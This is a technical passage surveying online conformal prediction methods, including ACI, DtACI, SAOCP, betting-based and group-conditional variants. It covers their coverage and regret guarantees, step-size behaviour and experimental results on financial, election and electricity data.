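Gibbs and Candès also ran ACI on the stocks for which a fixed level had failed. They define a stock's volatility on a given day as the square of its relative price change since the day before. Their model, GARCH(1,1), forecasts today's volatility as a constant plus a multiple of yesterday's volatility plus a multiple of yesterday's forecast. The score was the absolute forecast error divided by the forecast. The two methods they compared differed only in that one kept the level at 0.1 while the other updated it with γ = 0.005.

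They measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, each centred on the day being plotted. For comparison, they plotted the same moving average for simulated independent misses with probability 0.1, whose coverage over 500 days has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. ACI's coverage always stayed within the range expected from such a sequence, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The main plot shows only four stocks, chosen because the fixed level failed on them, so it exaggerates ACI's typical advantage. ACI's coverage was also good for the other eight stocks.

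Part of this success could be predicted from the telescoping sum. Over any 500 days, if the level starts and ends between 0 and 0.2, the number of misses is within 0.2/0.005 = 40 of the intended 50, so coverage is within 8 points of 90%. A two-year average can also hide a cluster of misses in a single month. The plots show coverage and the path of the level but not the size of the sets, so readers can't tell how much wider the sets had to be to improve coverage.

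When Gibbs and Candès used the absolute error as the score without dividing it by the forecast, ACI's coverage swung much more widely around 90%. Errors grow with volatility, so the distribution of the undivided score changes whenever the market becomes calmer or more turbulent, and ACI has to adjust its level. Dividing by the forecast removes most of this change, which leaves ACI less to correct. A larger step size removed only part of the extra variation in coverage.

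Their other experiment imitates the vote forecasts that *The Washington Post* published on the night of the 2020 US presidential election. The task was to predict Joe Biden's votes in each of 3,111 counties from its population's ethnicity, age, sex, income and education, as a relative change from the Democratic vote in 2016. After the first 500 counties had reported, the procedure for each new county was as follows:

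1. Split the counties reported so far at random, with three quarters for training and one quarter for calibration.
2. Fit a linear model of the 5% and 95% quantiles of the change in votes on the training counties.
3. Score each calibration county by how far its result lies outside the band between these two quantiles, with a negative score if it lies inside.
4. Widen the band by the threshold, or narrow it if the threshold is negative.

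The counties reported from east to west by time zone, in random order within each zone. With a fixed level, coverage over 300 counties dropped sharply whenever the reports moved to a new time zone. ACI kept it near 90%, with fluctuations similar to those that independent misses would produce. The simulated order left out another pattern of real election nights, in which large urban counties tend to report later than small rural ones.

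ACI can also help when conditions stay the same but successive errors resemble each other. Zaffran and colleagues simulated a series in which each forecast error was 0.99 times the previous one plus a small random term. Over 500 rounds, a fixed level covered 72.6% of outcomes and missed long runs of them. ACI covered 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05. They chose this single simulated path as an illustration.

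### Coverage in a single round

The long-run guarantee does not restrict the probability of a miss in any particular round. Gibbs and Candès bound this probability on average under a hidden Markov model. The environment has a state, such as a calm or a turbulent market, which ACI does not observe. The next state depends only on the current one, and the state determines the distribution of the data. The result requires several further assumptions:

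- Given the states, the rounds are independent of each other.
- The score function and the calibration scores never change.
- ACI has run for long enough that its starting level no longer matters, so that the level and the state together have reached a stationary distribution.
- Every state has a right level strictly between 0 and 1, at which the miss probability is exactly α.
- In every state, changing the level by some amount changes the miss probability by at most L times that amount.

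Let D be the average change in the right level from one round to the next. The average squared difference between the miss probability and α is then at most

L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2.

The proof tracks the squared distance between the current level and the right one. The feedback reduces this squared distance by an average of at least 2γ/L times the squared difference in miss probability. The randomness of individual misses adds at most γ², and changes of state add at most 2(1 + γ)D on average. In a stationary distribution, the reductions and additions must balance, which gives the bound. The term containing D is the error from following changes too slowly, and the other term is the error from reacting to chance.

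The bound is smallest at γ = √(2D), so faster changes require larger steps. For γ = 0.005 to be the best choice, D has to be 0.0000125, as when the right level moves by 0.05 once every 4,000 rounds. Even with L = 1, the smallest value it can take, the bound on the average squared difference is then 0.005. The typical difference could be 7 percentage points, with miss probabilities of 3% or 17% instead of 10%. If the right level moves by 0.05 every 40 rounds, the best step size is 0.05, and the bound guarantees very little because it allows a typical difference of 23 points.

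The assumptions also exclude simple cases. If errors are uniformly distributed and then double in size, no right level exists. If they are exponentially distributed and double, a right level exists, but the miss probability at level p is √p, whose slope grows without bound near zero, so no finite L is large enough. The theorem also does not cover either experiment, in which the models and the calibration scores changed continually. Gibbs and Candès do not expect the assumptions to hold exactly in practice, but they consider the results representative of how ACI behaves.

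Under the same model, they also bound the probability that the share of misses after T rounds differs from α by more than a given amount. This bound shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, like the one for independent coin flips, and for moderate T it can be weaker than the earlier bound, which assumes nothing. After 10,000 rounds with γ = 0.005, the earlier bound rules out a difference of 0.02, while the new bound on the probability of that difference is greater than 1, so it is uninformative. The new bound is more useful when conditions change slowly and the step size γ is correspondingly small, because the earlier bound grows like 1/γ even though slow changes should make the problem easier.

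The formula γ = √(2D) cannot be used directly, because nobody knows in advance how fast the right level will move. Gibbs and Candès chose γ = 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable in their experiments while letting it follow visible changes.

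## Oscillation under a constant step size, 2022 to 2024

Even if conditions never change and ACI has already reached the right level, the next outcome will move it, because a covered round raises the level by 0.1γ and a miss lowers it by 0.9γ. When the feedback instead corrects the threshold directly with a step size η, each round also moves the threshold, by at least η times the smaller of α and 1 − α, as Gui and colleagues point out. The update rule determines how far the setting strays from its right value and how quickly it returns.

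### The pull towards the right level

Let c be the slope of the miss-rate curve at the right level. If the level is too high by a small amount d, the miss probability is α + cd, and the average correction is γ(α − α − cd) = −cγd. After one round, the level is too high by (1 − cγ)d on average.

When calibration scores are plentiful and up to date, the miss rate equals the level (12% at a level of 0.12), so the slope c is 1. At γ = 0.005, each round then removes 0.5% of the error in the level on average, and half of it is gone after 138 rounds. The slope can be steeper when the scores are out of date. If prediction errors are exponentially distributed and have doubled since calibration, the miss probability at level p is √p. The slope at the right level of 0.01 is then 5, so near that level each round removes about 2.5% of the error on average.

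The product cγ determines how the averaged loop behaves:

- Below 1, the level approaches its right value smoothly from one side.
- Between 1 and 2, every correction overshoots, and the level alternates around its right value in shrinking swings.
- Above 2, the swings grow until the level leaves the range from 0 to 1 and the sets become infinite or empty.

At common step sizes, cγ is usually well below 1, but it can be larger in a system that collects thousands of outcomes and then makes one large correction based on their miss rate. Suppose c = 1 and the level starts at 0.12. With γ = 1.5, the next levels are 0.09, 0.105 and 0.0975. With γ = 2.5, they are 0.07, 0.145, 0.0325, 0.201 and −0.052. At a negative level the sets are infinite, so nothing misses and the level rises to 0.198. From then on, the system mostly switches between infinite sets and sets that miss about one outcome in five.

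### The push from single outcomes

When each correction uses a single outcome, chance moves the level even if cγ is small. A miss that occurs with probability 0.1 has variance α(1 − α) = 0.09, and the update multiplies this by γ². Meanwhile, the pull multiplies the existing variance V by (1 − cγ)² in every round. In the long run, the two effects balance:

V = (1 − cγ)²V + γ²α(1 − α).

For c = 1, the solution is V = γα(1 − α)/(2 − γ). The formula is approximate because it ignores what happens when the level leaves the range from 0 to 1. For α = 0.1, it gives:

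| Step size γ | Rounds to halve an error | Standard deviation of the level | Miss probability within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 138 | 0.015 | 8.5% to 11.5% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.048 | 5.2% to 14.8% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.069 | 3.1% to 16.9% |

Gibbs and Candès's step size therefore causes only mild movement in a stable environment. Their theorem for hidden Markov models allows a typical difference of 5 percentage points in this case, but the actual difference is 1.5 points.

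At γ = 0.1, a miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.01, and there is a 31% chance that another miss within the next eight rounds takes it below zero. For independent scores with perfectly known quantiles, the exact long-run distribution of the level is below zero in 5.5% of rounds. ACI therefore issues an infinite set about once every 18 rounds, even though the score distribution stays the same.

The same calculation applies to a threshold, with the density of scores at the threshold as the slope. In the electricity example, errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 megawatts, so their density is 0.1 per megawatt and a step size of 1 megawatt behaves like γ = 0.1. The threshold is typically 0.7 megawatts away from its correct value of 9, and in about one round in 18 it exceeds 10, the largest possible error.

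### What the movement does to interval length

Zaffran and colleagues analysed the cost of this movement by treating the level itself as a Markov chain, as Gibbs and Candès had treated the state of the environment. Their first theorem assumes exchangeable scores, a rational α, and a perfectly known quantile function that is smooth and bounded. The level can then take only finitely many values, and the average interval length converges. For small γ, it exceeds the length at a fixed level by about

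½γα(1 − α)Q″(1 − α),

where Q″ is the curvature of the quantile function of the scores.

The extra length comes from the shape of the tail. For normally distributed errors, the 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations to each side of the forecast. Lowering the level by 0.048 widens this to 1.94, while raising it by the same amount narrows it to 1.45. The average of the two is 1.69, so oscillating around the right level makes the intervals wider on average. For α = 0.1, the formula gives intervals that are 1.6% longer at γ = 0.03 and 2.6% longer at γ = 0.05. (The paper prints 3.38% for the second step size and α = 0.01 for both, which does not agree with its formula.) These percentages leave out infinite intervals because the assumption of bounded scores rules them out. Infinite intervals are the larger problem in practice, and in the simulations of Zaffran and colleagues they occurred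 at γ = 0.05 even when successive errors were almost independent.

When successive errors resemble each other, feedback is more useful because a miss today makes a large error tomorrow more likely. Zaffran and colleagues modelled this by setting each error to φ times the previous one plus new noise. They proved that the average interval length again converges but had no formula for the limit, so they simulated series of a million rounds with 100 values of γ between 0 and 0.2. With independent errors (φ = 0), the intervals were shortest without feedback (γ = 0), and the results for φ = 0.6 were very similar. With strongly correlated errors, increasing γ shortened the intervals until infinite intervals became too frequent.

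The best step size rose with the correlation at first, then fell as φ approached 1. Zaffran and colleagues explain that with moderate correlation, the loop has to react quickly, before the resemblance between errors fades. With very strong correlation, the resemblance lasts longer, and a smaller step gives steadier intervals. A user would therefore have to know how correlated the errors are to choose γ well.

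They also forecast French electricity prices for every hour of 2019, using the three preceding years for training and calibration. Those years contained extreme peaks: the price reached about €800 per megawatt-hour in autumn 2016, while the 2019 average was about €40. Without feedback, the intervals were too wide and covered more than 90% of prices. ACI had the shortest median length among the methods with correct coverage at both γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, so a fivefold difference in step size mattered little here. However, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes ACI as highly sensitive to step size in practice. Zaffran and colleagues proposed running several step sizes at once and combining their intervals to avoid having to choose one.

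### Coverage of 0 and 1, infinitely often

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, proved that a constant step size prevents the threshold from settling, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. If the score function is fixed, with values between 0 and B, and α is rational, then with probability one the instantaneous coverage is exactly 0 in infinitely many rounds and exactly 1 in infinitely many others. If retraining keeps changing the score function, coverage still comes arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 again and again.

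The proof relies on long runs of consecutive misses. Suppose coverage stayed at or below 99%. Every round would then have at least a 1% chance of a miss. A fixed number N of consecutive misses is enough to raise the threshold from its lowest possible value to B, where coverage is 1. For scores between 0 and 1 and η = 0.05, N is 23. The chance of 23 such misses is at least 0.01^23, which is tiny but does not shrink over time, so such runs occur repeatedly. The same argument works for any limit below 100%, and long runs of covered rounds take coverage towards 0. A rational α restricts the threshold to finitely many values, so coverage reaches the extremes instead of only approaching them.

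An event that happens infinitely often can still be very rare. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η = 0.1, the threshold exceeds the largest score about once in 18 rounds, which makes the set contain everything. It falls to zero, which leaves the set empty, less than once in 10^40 rounds, because it drops by only 0.01 per covered round and covered rounds become less likely as it drops. In this example, only the sets that contain everything are a practical problem.

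### Steps that shrink

The remedy of Angelopoulos and colleagues is to let the step size decay. The threshold follows the same rule as before, with η_t in place of η:

q_(t+1) = q_t + η_t(err_t − α).

"Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes" recommends steps proportional to t^(−1/2 − ε) for a small positive ε, and uses η_t = t^(−0.6) in its experiments. This step size falls from 1 in the first round to 0.063 in round 100 and 0.004 in round 10,000.

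Their first theorem shows that long-run coverage survives on every sequence. If the scores and the starting threshold lie between 0 and B and the steps never increase, the share of misses after T rounds differs from α by at most

(B + η_1)/(η_T T).

As with ACI, the threshold stays within a bounded range, so any two of its values differ by at most B + η_1. But the updates no longer cancel when added up, because a given movement of the threshold represents more misses when the steps are small. The proof uses the fact that the weight 1/η_t is the sum of its increases up to round t. Each increase then multiplies one net movement of the threshold, which is at most B + η_1, and the increases add up to 1/η_T, which gives the bound.

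Smaller steps weaken this guarantee. For scores between 0 and 1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.0021 with a constant step of 0.05 and 0.050 with steps of t^(−0.6). At α = 0.1, this guarantees between 979 and 1,021 misses with the constant step, but only between 498 and 1,502 with the decaying steps. The decaying steps would need about 28 million rounds to reach a bound of 0.0021.

In exchange, the second main result shows that the threshold can settle. It again assumes independent draws from one distribution and a fixed, bounded score function, and it requires a unique 90% point. If the steps add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, the threshold converges to that point with probability one. If the scores also have a continuous distribution, instantaneous coverage converges to 90%. The infinite sum lets the threshold move any distance, and the finite sum of squares makes the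 accumulated noise die out. Steps of t^(−a) meet both conditions if a is greater than 1/2 and at most 1, but at a = 1 the worst-case bound no longer shrinks, so keeping both guarantees requires a strictly between 1/2 and 1. The result extends to models retrained along the way, provided that the score functions converge.

The variance formula for a constant step roughly indicates how steady the threshold becomes. With evenly spread scores, the miss probability in round 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a constant step of 0.05. Taking the 90% point of all 10,000 past scores would reduce it to 0.3 points, but that method has no guarantee on arbitrary sequences. Gui and colleagues later determined how much of this extra error the guarantee makes unavoidable.

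### Steadier sets and less steady averages

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared a constant step size of 0.05 with a decaying one of t^(−0.6) on two datasets, both with a 90% coverage target. The first was a record of electricity demand in New South Wales, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, whose distribution shifts considerably. The forecast was the average demand between 24 and 48 hours earlier. They ran the methods on every second measurement and used the others to estimate the instantaneous coverage. The second dataset was 45,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 5,000 more for estimating coverage. The photographs were shuffled, which makes them exchangeable.

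On both datasets, instantaneous coverage stayed close to 90% with decaying steps but kept oscillating with the constant step. Long-run coverage was practically the same for both. Coverage over the last 1,000 rounds was steadier with the constant step, but Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. After several chance misses in a row, the constant-step method produces an excessively wide set that is certain to cover.

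The telescoping sum implies that, for uniformly distributed scores and η = 0.05, the surplus of misses over 1,000 rounds has a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with 9.5 for a forecaster who always uses the exact 90% threshold. Coverage that is steadier than chance allows is a sign that the method keeps adjusting its sets to make up for luck.

A larger test used 3,000 series from M4, a public collection of 100,000 varied time series. It also included decaying steps that start again from a large value when the method detects a change. The averages over all series were:

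| Steps | Coverage | Variance of the threshold relative to that of the scores | Infinite sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90.2% | 1.58 | 1.12% |
| Decaying | 90.0% | 1.32 | 0.69% |
| Decaying with resets | 88.5% | 1.14 | 0.50% |

Decaying steps reduced the number of infinite sets by more than a third without lowering coverage. Resets reduced it further, but coverage fell 1.5 points below the target, so part of the extra reduction may reflect smaller sets.

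### Slower response to a later shift

A method whose steps have become small also responds slowly when conditions change. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, then double after 10,000 rounds. Coverage drops from 90% to 45%, and the threshold has to rise from 0.45 to 0.9 to restore it. With a constant step of 0.05, the method recovers half of the lost coverage in about 14 rounds, and the full adjustment produces 9 excess misses. With steps of t^(−0.6), recovering half takes about 175 rounds, and the full adjustment produces more than 110 excess misses. If the same shift came after a million rounds, recovering half with these shrinking steps would take about 2,800 rounds.

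The resets address this weakness. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved a version of their bound for steps that may grow as well as shrink. This version replaces 1/η_T with the total size of the increases and decreases in 1/η_t, so every reset weakens the guarantee. For T = 10,000 and steps of t^(−0.6), one restart halfway through roughly doubles the bound, from 0.050 to 0.099. Coverage still converges to the target if resets are rare enough and the steps do not become too small.

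Their experiments triggered a reset after 10 consecutive misses or 30 consecutive covered rounds. In a simulation of 4,000 rounds, the mean score jumped by two standard deviations after every 1,000 rounds, and the version with resets caught up faster, especially after the later jumps. But this trigger is crude. At 90% coverage, a run of 30 covered rounds occurs by chance about once every 226 rounds. On unchanging data, the step would typically shrink only to about 4% of its initial size before the next reset, so the threshold would never settle. The trigger can also be slow to detect a real change. If coverage fell to 45% and the threshold stayed where it was, 10 consecutive misses would take an average of 875 rounds to appear.

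Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, present an algorithm that tests for drift and updates the set of past scores used for calibration, instead of increasing the step size. They measure its performance by the expected gap between instantaneous coverage and the target, summed over all rounds. For independent data, this total is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method can guarantee, whether the distribution changes abruptly or gradually. The result does not cover dependent data or outcomes chosen by an adversary.

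Decaying steps have not replaced constant ones. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), which applies the feedback separately to each type of cell in a biological labelling task, found that decaying steps brought coverage closer to the target for some cell types and periods, and constant steps for others. The method therefore keeps constant steps as its default. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues also consider a constant step reasonable when the scores vary a lot, as they do when a dynamical system generates them. They suggest treating the update as a control algorithm in such cases, but warn that the threshold can fluctuate wildly and produce many infinite and empty sets.

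## Choosing the step size automatically, and the limits of regret, 2022 to 2026

To avoid choosing a step size in advance, one can run many copies of ACI, each with its own step size, and give the most weight to the copies whose levels have recently fitted the outcomes best. Zaffran and colleagues point out that this adds little computation because all the copies share the same model and past scores.

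### Weighting many copies

Gibbs and Candès (2023) developed this idea in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*. Their method, dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI), first appeared in 2022 under the name FACI. It runs eight copies with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, each twice the one before. All copies start with equal weight, and each round with α = 0.1 goes as follows:

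1. Issue the prediction set at the weighted average of the copies' levels.
2. When the outcome arrives, find β, the highest level at which the set would still have contained it. If the outcome's score exceeds 98% of past scores, for example, β is 0.02.
3. Charge each copy the pinball loss of its level. This is 0.9 × (level − β) if the copy's own set would have missed, and 0.1 × (β − level) otherwise.
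4. Multiply each copy's weight by exp(−κ × loss), where κ determines how fast the weights react.
5. Take a small share σ of the total weight and divide it equally among all copies.
6. Update each copy's level by the ACI rule, using its own step size and its own misses.

Suppose two copies have equal weights, one with a level of 0.10 and the other with 0.04, when an outcome with β = 0.02 arrives. Both prediction sets would have missed it, with losses of 0.072 and 0.018. Gibbs and Candès tune the method for windows of 500 rounds, which gives κ = 2.76 and σ = 0.001. With these values, the first copy's weight falls from 50% to 46% and the second's rises to 54%.

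Step 5 lets a copy recover after a long period of poor performance. Suppose a copy with a large step loses 0.01 more per round than the others over 5,000 calm rounds, and then conditions change and it loses 0.05 less per round. Without step 5, it would need 1,000 rounds to make up its deficit of 50. With step 5, its weight never falls below σ/8, and it reaches half of the total weight within about 65 rounds.

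AgACI, an aggregation method Zaffran and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead evaluates each copy by its losses since the start. The original version also combines the lower and upper ends of the copies' intervals separately, as *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) notes. That paper still uses both methods as benchmarks, with a ninth step size of 0.256.

Gibbs and Candès compared the two methods on simulated data whose mean jumped back and forth, with jumps twenty times as large in the middle third as elsewhere. AgACI was slow to increase its average step size when the large jumps began and never reduced it when they ended. On unchanging data, AgACI was slightly more accurate because it could settle on one step size.

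Mixing the copies breaks the telescoping sum behind ACI's guarantee. Each copy's surplus of misses still equals the drop in its level divided by its step size, but the published set is not any single copy's set. Gibbs and Candès prove long-run coverage only if κ and σ shrink to zero, which makes DtACI give more weight to old data. But they recommend constant or slowly varying values, and report that the long-run miss rate can then be slightly off target. They know of only experimental evidence that AgACI achieves long-run coverage.

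### What regret promises over a short window

Regret is a method's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed setting chosen in hindsight. If scores lie between 0 and 1, gradient descent on the threshold with a step size of 1/√T has regret of at most √T over T rounds, so the average excess loss goes to zero as T grows. But over 10,000 rounds this bound is 100, and missing every outcome in 100 consecutive rounds adds at most 90 to the loss, so the bound gives no guarantee for a window of 100 rounds.

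Adaptive regret is the largest regret in any window of k consecutive rounds, measured against the best fixed setting for that window. If scores are 1 in the first half of the data and 100 in the second, a method with low adaptive regret when k is half the number of rounds has to do well in both halves.

DtACI has a guarantee of this kind for one window length chosen in advance. The bound on excess loss grows with the total movement of the right level within the window. Unlike the 2021 result for hidden Markov models, the guarantee still holds if engineers keep retraining the model. But its constants are large. Over 500 rounds without any change, the bound on the average excess loss is about 0.7, while the right level has an average loss of only 0.045. The theorem also assumes that the largest step size is above 1, which was not true in the experiments.

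*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the adaptive regret for all window lengths at once. Its method, SAOCP, adjusts thresholds instead of levels, and its copies differ in lifetime instead of step size. A new copy starts in every round t and runs for g times the largest power of two that divides t, where g is a fixed multiplier. For example, a copy that starts in round 95 runs for g rounds, and one that starts in round 96 runs for 32g. Each copy begins at the latest combined threshold with a large step size, which then shrinks. Some copies are therefore always new enough to react quickly, while at most g log₂ t are active at a time.

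For scores between 0 and D, SAOCP's regret in any window of length k is at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)). With T = 10,000, this bound is below the largest possible regret only for windows longer than about 2,800 rounds. The method also requires D as an input. Its coverage guarantee applies only to a randomized version and depends on how smoothly the weights change.

The experiments used much shorter windows. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested the methods on the last 120 observations of each of 4,227 daily series from the M4 collection, with outcomes arriving in batches of 30. The table gives averages for forecasts by boosted decision trees, with a target of 90%. SF-OGD (scale-free online gradient descent) is the rule that each SAOCP copy follows. Here it runs as a single copy from start to finish.

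| Method | Coverage | Median width | Largest coverage error in any 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of all past scores | 76.9% | 0.184 | 0.466 |
| DtACI on levels | 84.6% | 0.169 | 0.308 |
| DtACI on thresholds | 87.5% | 0.169 | 0.240 |
| SF-OGD | 87.3% | 0.173 | 0.246 |
| SAOCP | 86.9% | 0.162 | 0.213 |

SAOCP had the narrowest intervals and the smallest local error, though its intervals may be narrower partly because it covered slightly less than DtACI on thresholds. Some local error is unavoidable, because chance alone often produces a 20-round stretch with five misses somewhere in 120 rounds, which gives an error of 0.15. Switching DtACI from levels to thresholds helped more than the further switch to SAOCP.

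### Betting instead of a step size

DtACI requires a list of step sizes, and SAOCP requires an upper limit on the scores. The algorithm in *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* requires neither. It treats the threshold as a gambler's stake. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, wins 0.9 times the stake after a miss, and loses 0.1 times the stake after a covered round. The next stake is the current wealth multiplied by

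(misses so far − 0.1t)/(t + 1),

where t is the number of rounds so far.

During a run of misses, both the wealth and the fraction bet grow, so the threshold rises almost exponentially. In the electricity example, seven misses at the start raise the threshold from 0 to 0.45, 0.84, 1.46, 2.50, 4.30, 7.41 and then 12.8 megawatts. If the engineers had recorded errors in kilowatts, the threshold would pass 9,000 after 19 misses, whereas a fixed step size of 1 would need 10,000 misses.

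The formula also has a weakness, because the stake is positive only when misses exceed 10% of the rounds so far. The method therefore issues intervals of positive width only while it has missed too often, which helps explain why its coverage was slightly low in the experiments. It covered about 89% of outcomes on Australian electricity demand, compared with 89.8% to 89.9% for gradient descent, and about 85% on the prices of five stocks, compared with 85.4% to 86.4%. Coverage still converges to the target if the scores are bounded, even if the user does not know the bound.

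This betting rule is designed for symmetric coins, but a miss moves the total by 0.9 and a covered round by only 0.1. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* adapts it to this asymmetry by imagining two assets. One multiplies the money invested in it by 10 after a miss and becomes worthless after a covered round. The other becomes worthless after a miss and multiplies the money by 10/9 after a covered round. In round t, the method puts a fraction λ = (misses so far + ½)/t of its wealth W into the first asset and sets the threshold to

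W(λ − α)/(α(1 − α)).

The first threshold is 4.44. If it misses, W rises to 5 and the next threshold is 36.1. If it covers, W falls to 0.56 and the next threshold is 0.93.

For scores of up to 10 megawatts, this method's miss rate is provably within 1.9 percentage points of 10% after 10,000 rounds, close to the 1.8-point bound for ACI with γ = 0.005. Expressing the same scores in kilowatts raises the method's bound only to 2.3 points, because the bound depends on the scale of the scores only through a logarithm. For the same reason, the miss rate converges to 10% even if the scores grow over time like a power of t.

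In a test on American Express share prices with a 95% target, the portfolio method covered 93.2% of outcomes with an average interval length of 14.8. The earlier betting method covered 92.0% with an average length of 16.9. SF-OGD covered 94.8% with an average length of 16.4, but it used the step size that was best in hindsight. DtACI covered 95.6%, but at least a tenth of its intervals were infinite. Because the methods' coverage differed, the comparison was repeated for 50 targets, and the portfolio method had the shortest average intervals at any given coverage between 75% and 95%.

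### Perfect coverage without information

A forecaster who ignores the data and cycles through nine full sets and one empty set has a miss rate within 1/T of α = 0.1 after T rounds, which is a stronger guarantee than any method in the ACI family has.

Adding average width as a second criterion does not necessarily expose this method. If the town's forecast errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 megawatts, an interval of 10 megawatts either side of the forecast contains every outcome. Using that interval on nine days out of ten, and one of zero width on the tenth, gives an average of 9 megawatts either side, the same as using the correct 90% interval every day.

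The pinball loss does show the difference. If an empty set counts as a threshold of zero, the average loss is 0.5 on the nine days with full sets and 4.5 on the tenth. The average over all ten days is 0.9, twice the 0.45 that a constant threshold of 9 megawatts would give. The regret therefore grows by 0.45 per day and reaches 4,500 after 10,000 days, while gradient descent with a well-chosen step size guarantees a regret of at most 1,000. This is why Bhatnagar and colleagues report regret alongside coverage.

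### Low regret without coverage

Low regret does not guarantee the target coverage either, as Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) show in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*. In their example, the target coverage is 50%, and the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1. A method that alternates between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9 misses every time, but only by 0.1, so its pinball loss is 0.05 per round. Any fixed threshold between 0.5 and 1 has an average loss of 0.125, so the method has negative regret despite zero coverage. The same happens with a 90% target if the thresholds alternate between 0.48 and 0.98, which gives an average loss of 0.018, compared with 0.025 for the best fixed threshold.

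The method beats every fixed threshold because it varies its threshold with the score. This doesn't require an opponent. Suppose each case is independently type A or type B with equal probability, and type A always has a score of 0.5 and type B a score of 1. A method that sees the type before choosing its threshold can produce the same misses, even though the cases are independent draws from one distribution.

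Low regret does imply coverage if the method has no such information and the scores are drawn independently from a suitably smooth distribution. The method then cannot predict the next score, so it can achieve a low loss only by keeping the threshold near the true quantile. ACI's guarantee on arbitrary sequences has to come from its telescoping sum, not from the regret bound of gradient descent.

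Ramalingam and colleagues restore the link with swap regret, which compares a method's loss with the loss it would have had under any rule that replaces each threshold value with another. In their example, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 would reduce the loss to zero, so the swap regret is large. Low swap regret means that, in the rounds where the method used a particular threshold, no other fixed threshold would have done much better. That threshold must then be close to the correct quantile of the scores in those rounds.

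A nearly correct threshold still guarantees nearly correct coverage only under a smoothness condition. If every score equals 0.537 and the method can use only multiples of 0.01, the best choice is 0.54, which covers every outcome. Ramalingam and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the scores in each group of rounds are spread out. Under this assumption, low swap regret implies the right coverage at every threshold, and the converse holds.

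### Multivalid coverage

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) had already given a method for this stronger kind of coverage. Threshold-calibrated coverage requires 90% of sets to contain the outcome among the rounds in which the threshold fell into a given narrow range. The cycle of full and empty sets fails this requirement because it covers 100% of outcomes at one threshold and 0% at the other. Multivalid coverage requires the same within each of several groups chosen by the user, which may overlap, such as women and patients over 60.

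Threshold calibration is the counterpart of calibration for probability forecasts, and no method can guarantee it on every sequence without randomizing. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and an opponent can compute each threshold in advance, the opponent can place every score just above the threshold. Every threshold below 1 then covers 0% of outcomes, and a threshold of 1 covers 100%. ACI would still achieve 90% coverage overall by mixing the two, but it would not be threshold-calibrated. The guarantee of Bastani and colleagues therefore applies to a method that may randomize, and its probabilities include the method's random draws.

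Multivalid coverage also requires a lot of data. With 20 ranges of thresholds and 12 groups, the method has to keep 240 coverage rates near 90%. Even if every set had exactly a 90% chance of covering, a rate based on 100 rounds would have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The bound of Bastani and colleagues shrinks at the same rate as this standard deviation, 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds with the given group and range. An earlier algorithm had a bound of order √T/n, which gives no useful guarantee for n = 100 and T = 10,000. It also had to solve an exponentially large optimization problem in every round.

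The method, called MVP, adapts slowly to changes because it chooses thresholds by their coverage over the whole record. In simulations by Gibbs and Candès, it performed well on unchanging data but failed to track gradual drift or sudden jumps.

### Coverage for each group

Dropping the requirement for each threshold makes group coverage easier. Some guarantee for groups is necessary because a method with 90% coverage overall can miss every member of a group that makes up 10% of cases, as Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*.

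Ramalingam and colleagues extend ACI by giving each group its own parameter, starting at zero. The threshold for a case is the sum of the parameters of all its groups. For a 70-year-old woman, it could be the parameter for women plus the one for patients over 60. After a miss, each of these parameters rises by 0.9η, and after a covered round, each falls by 0.1η. By the same telescoping sum as before, a group's surplus of misses equals its parameter divided by η.

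The proof must still show that the parameters stay small. ACI's argument limits only their sum, so one parameter could keep growing while another falls. Ramalingam and colleagues track the sum of the squared parameters. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a miss can happen only when the threshold is below 1, and a covered round only when it is at least 0. Each round can therefore add only a limited amount to the sum of squares, so no parameter can grow faster than √T. With 12 groups, η = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound guarantees the miss rate in a group of 1,000 cases only to within 34 percentage points of its target.

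In practice, the parameters stayed much smaller. One experiment predicted the incomes of 52,794 people from census data, processing all Californians before any Pennsylvanians, and tracked coverage by race and sex. The group version of ACI reached 90% coverage faster than MVP did, and MVP did not fully converge for some small groups. The comparison did not cover set size. At η = 1, one miss raises each parameter involved by 0.9, almost the whole range of the scores, and the usual regret bound is uninformative.

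Bharti and colleagues remove the step size by running one portfolio game per group and adding up the stakes. For the same group of 1,000 cases, their bound is about 7 percentage points instead of 34. As the number of rounds grows, it shrinks slightly more slowly than the fixed-step bound, by a logarithmic factor.

### When a regret bound does imply coverage

*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* also identifies a form of regret that implies coverage on every sequence. Linearized regret replaces each round's loss by its tangent line at the threshold the method used. With slope g_t = −0.9 after a miss and 0.1 after a covered round, the linearized regret against a fixed threshold u is

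R(u) = the sum of g_t(q_t − u) over all rounds.

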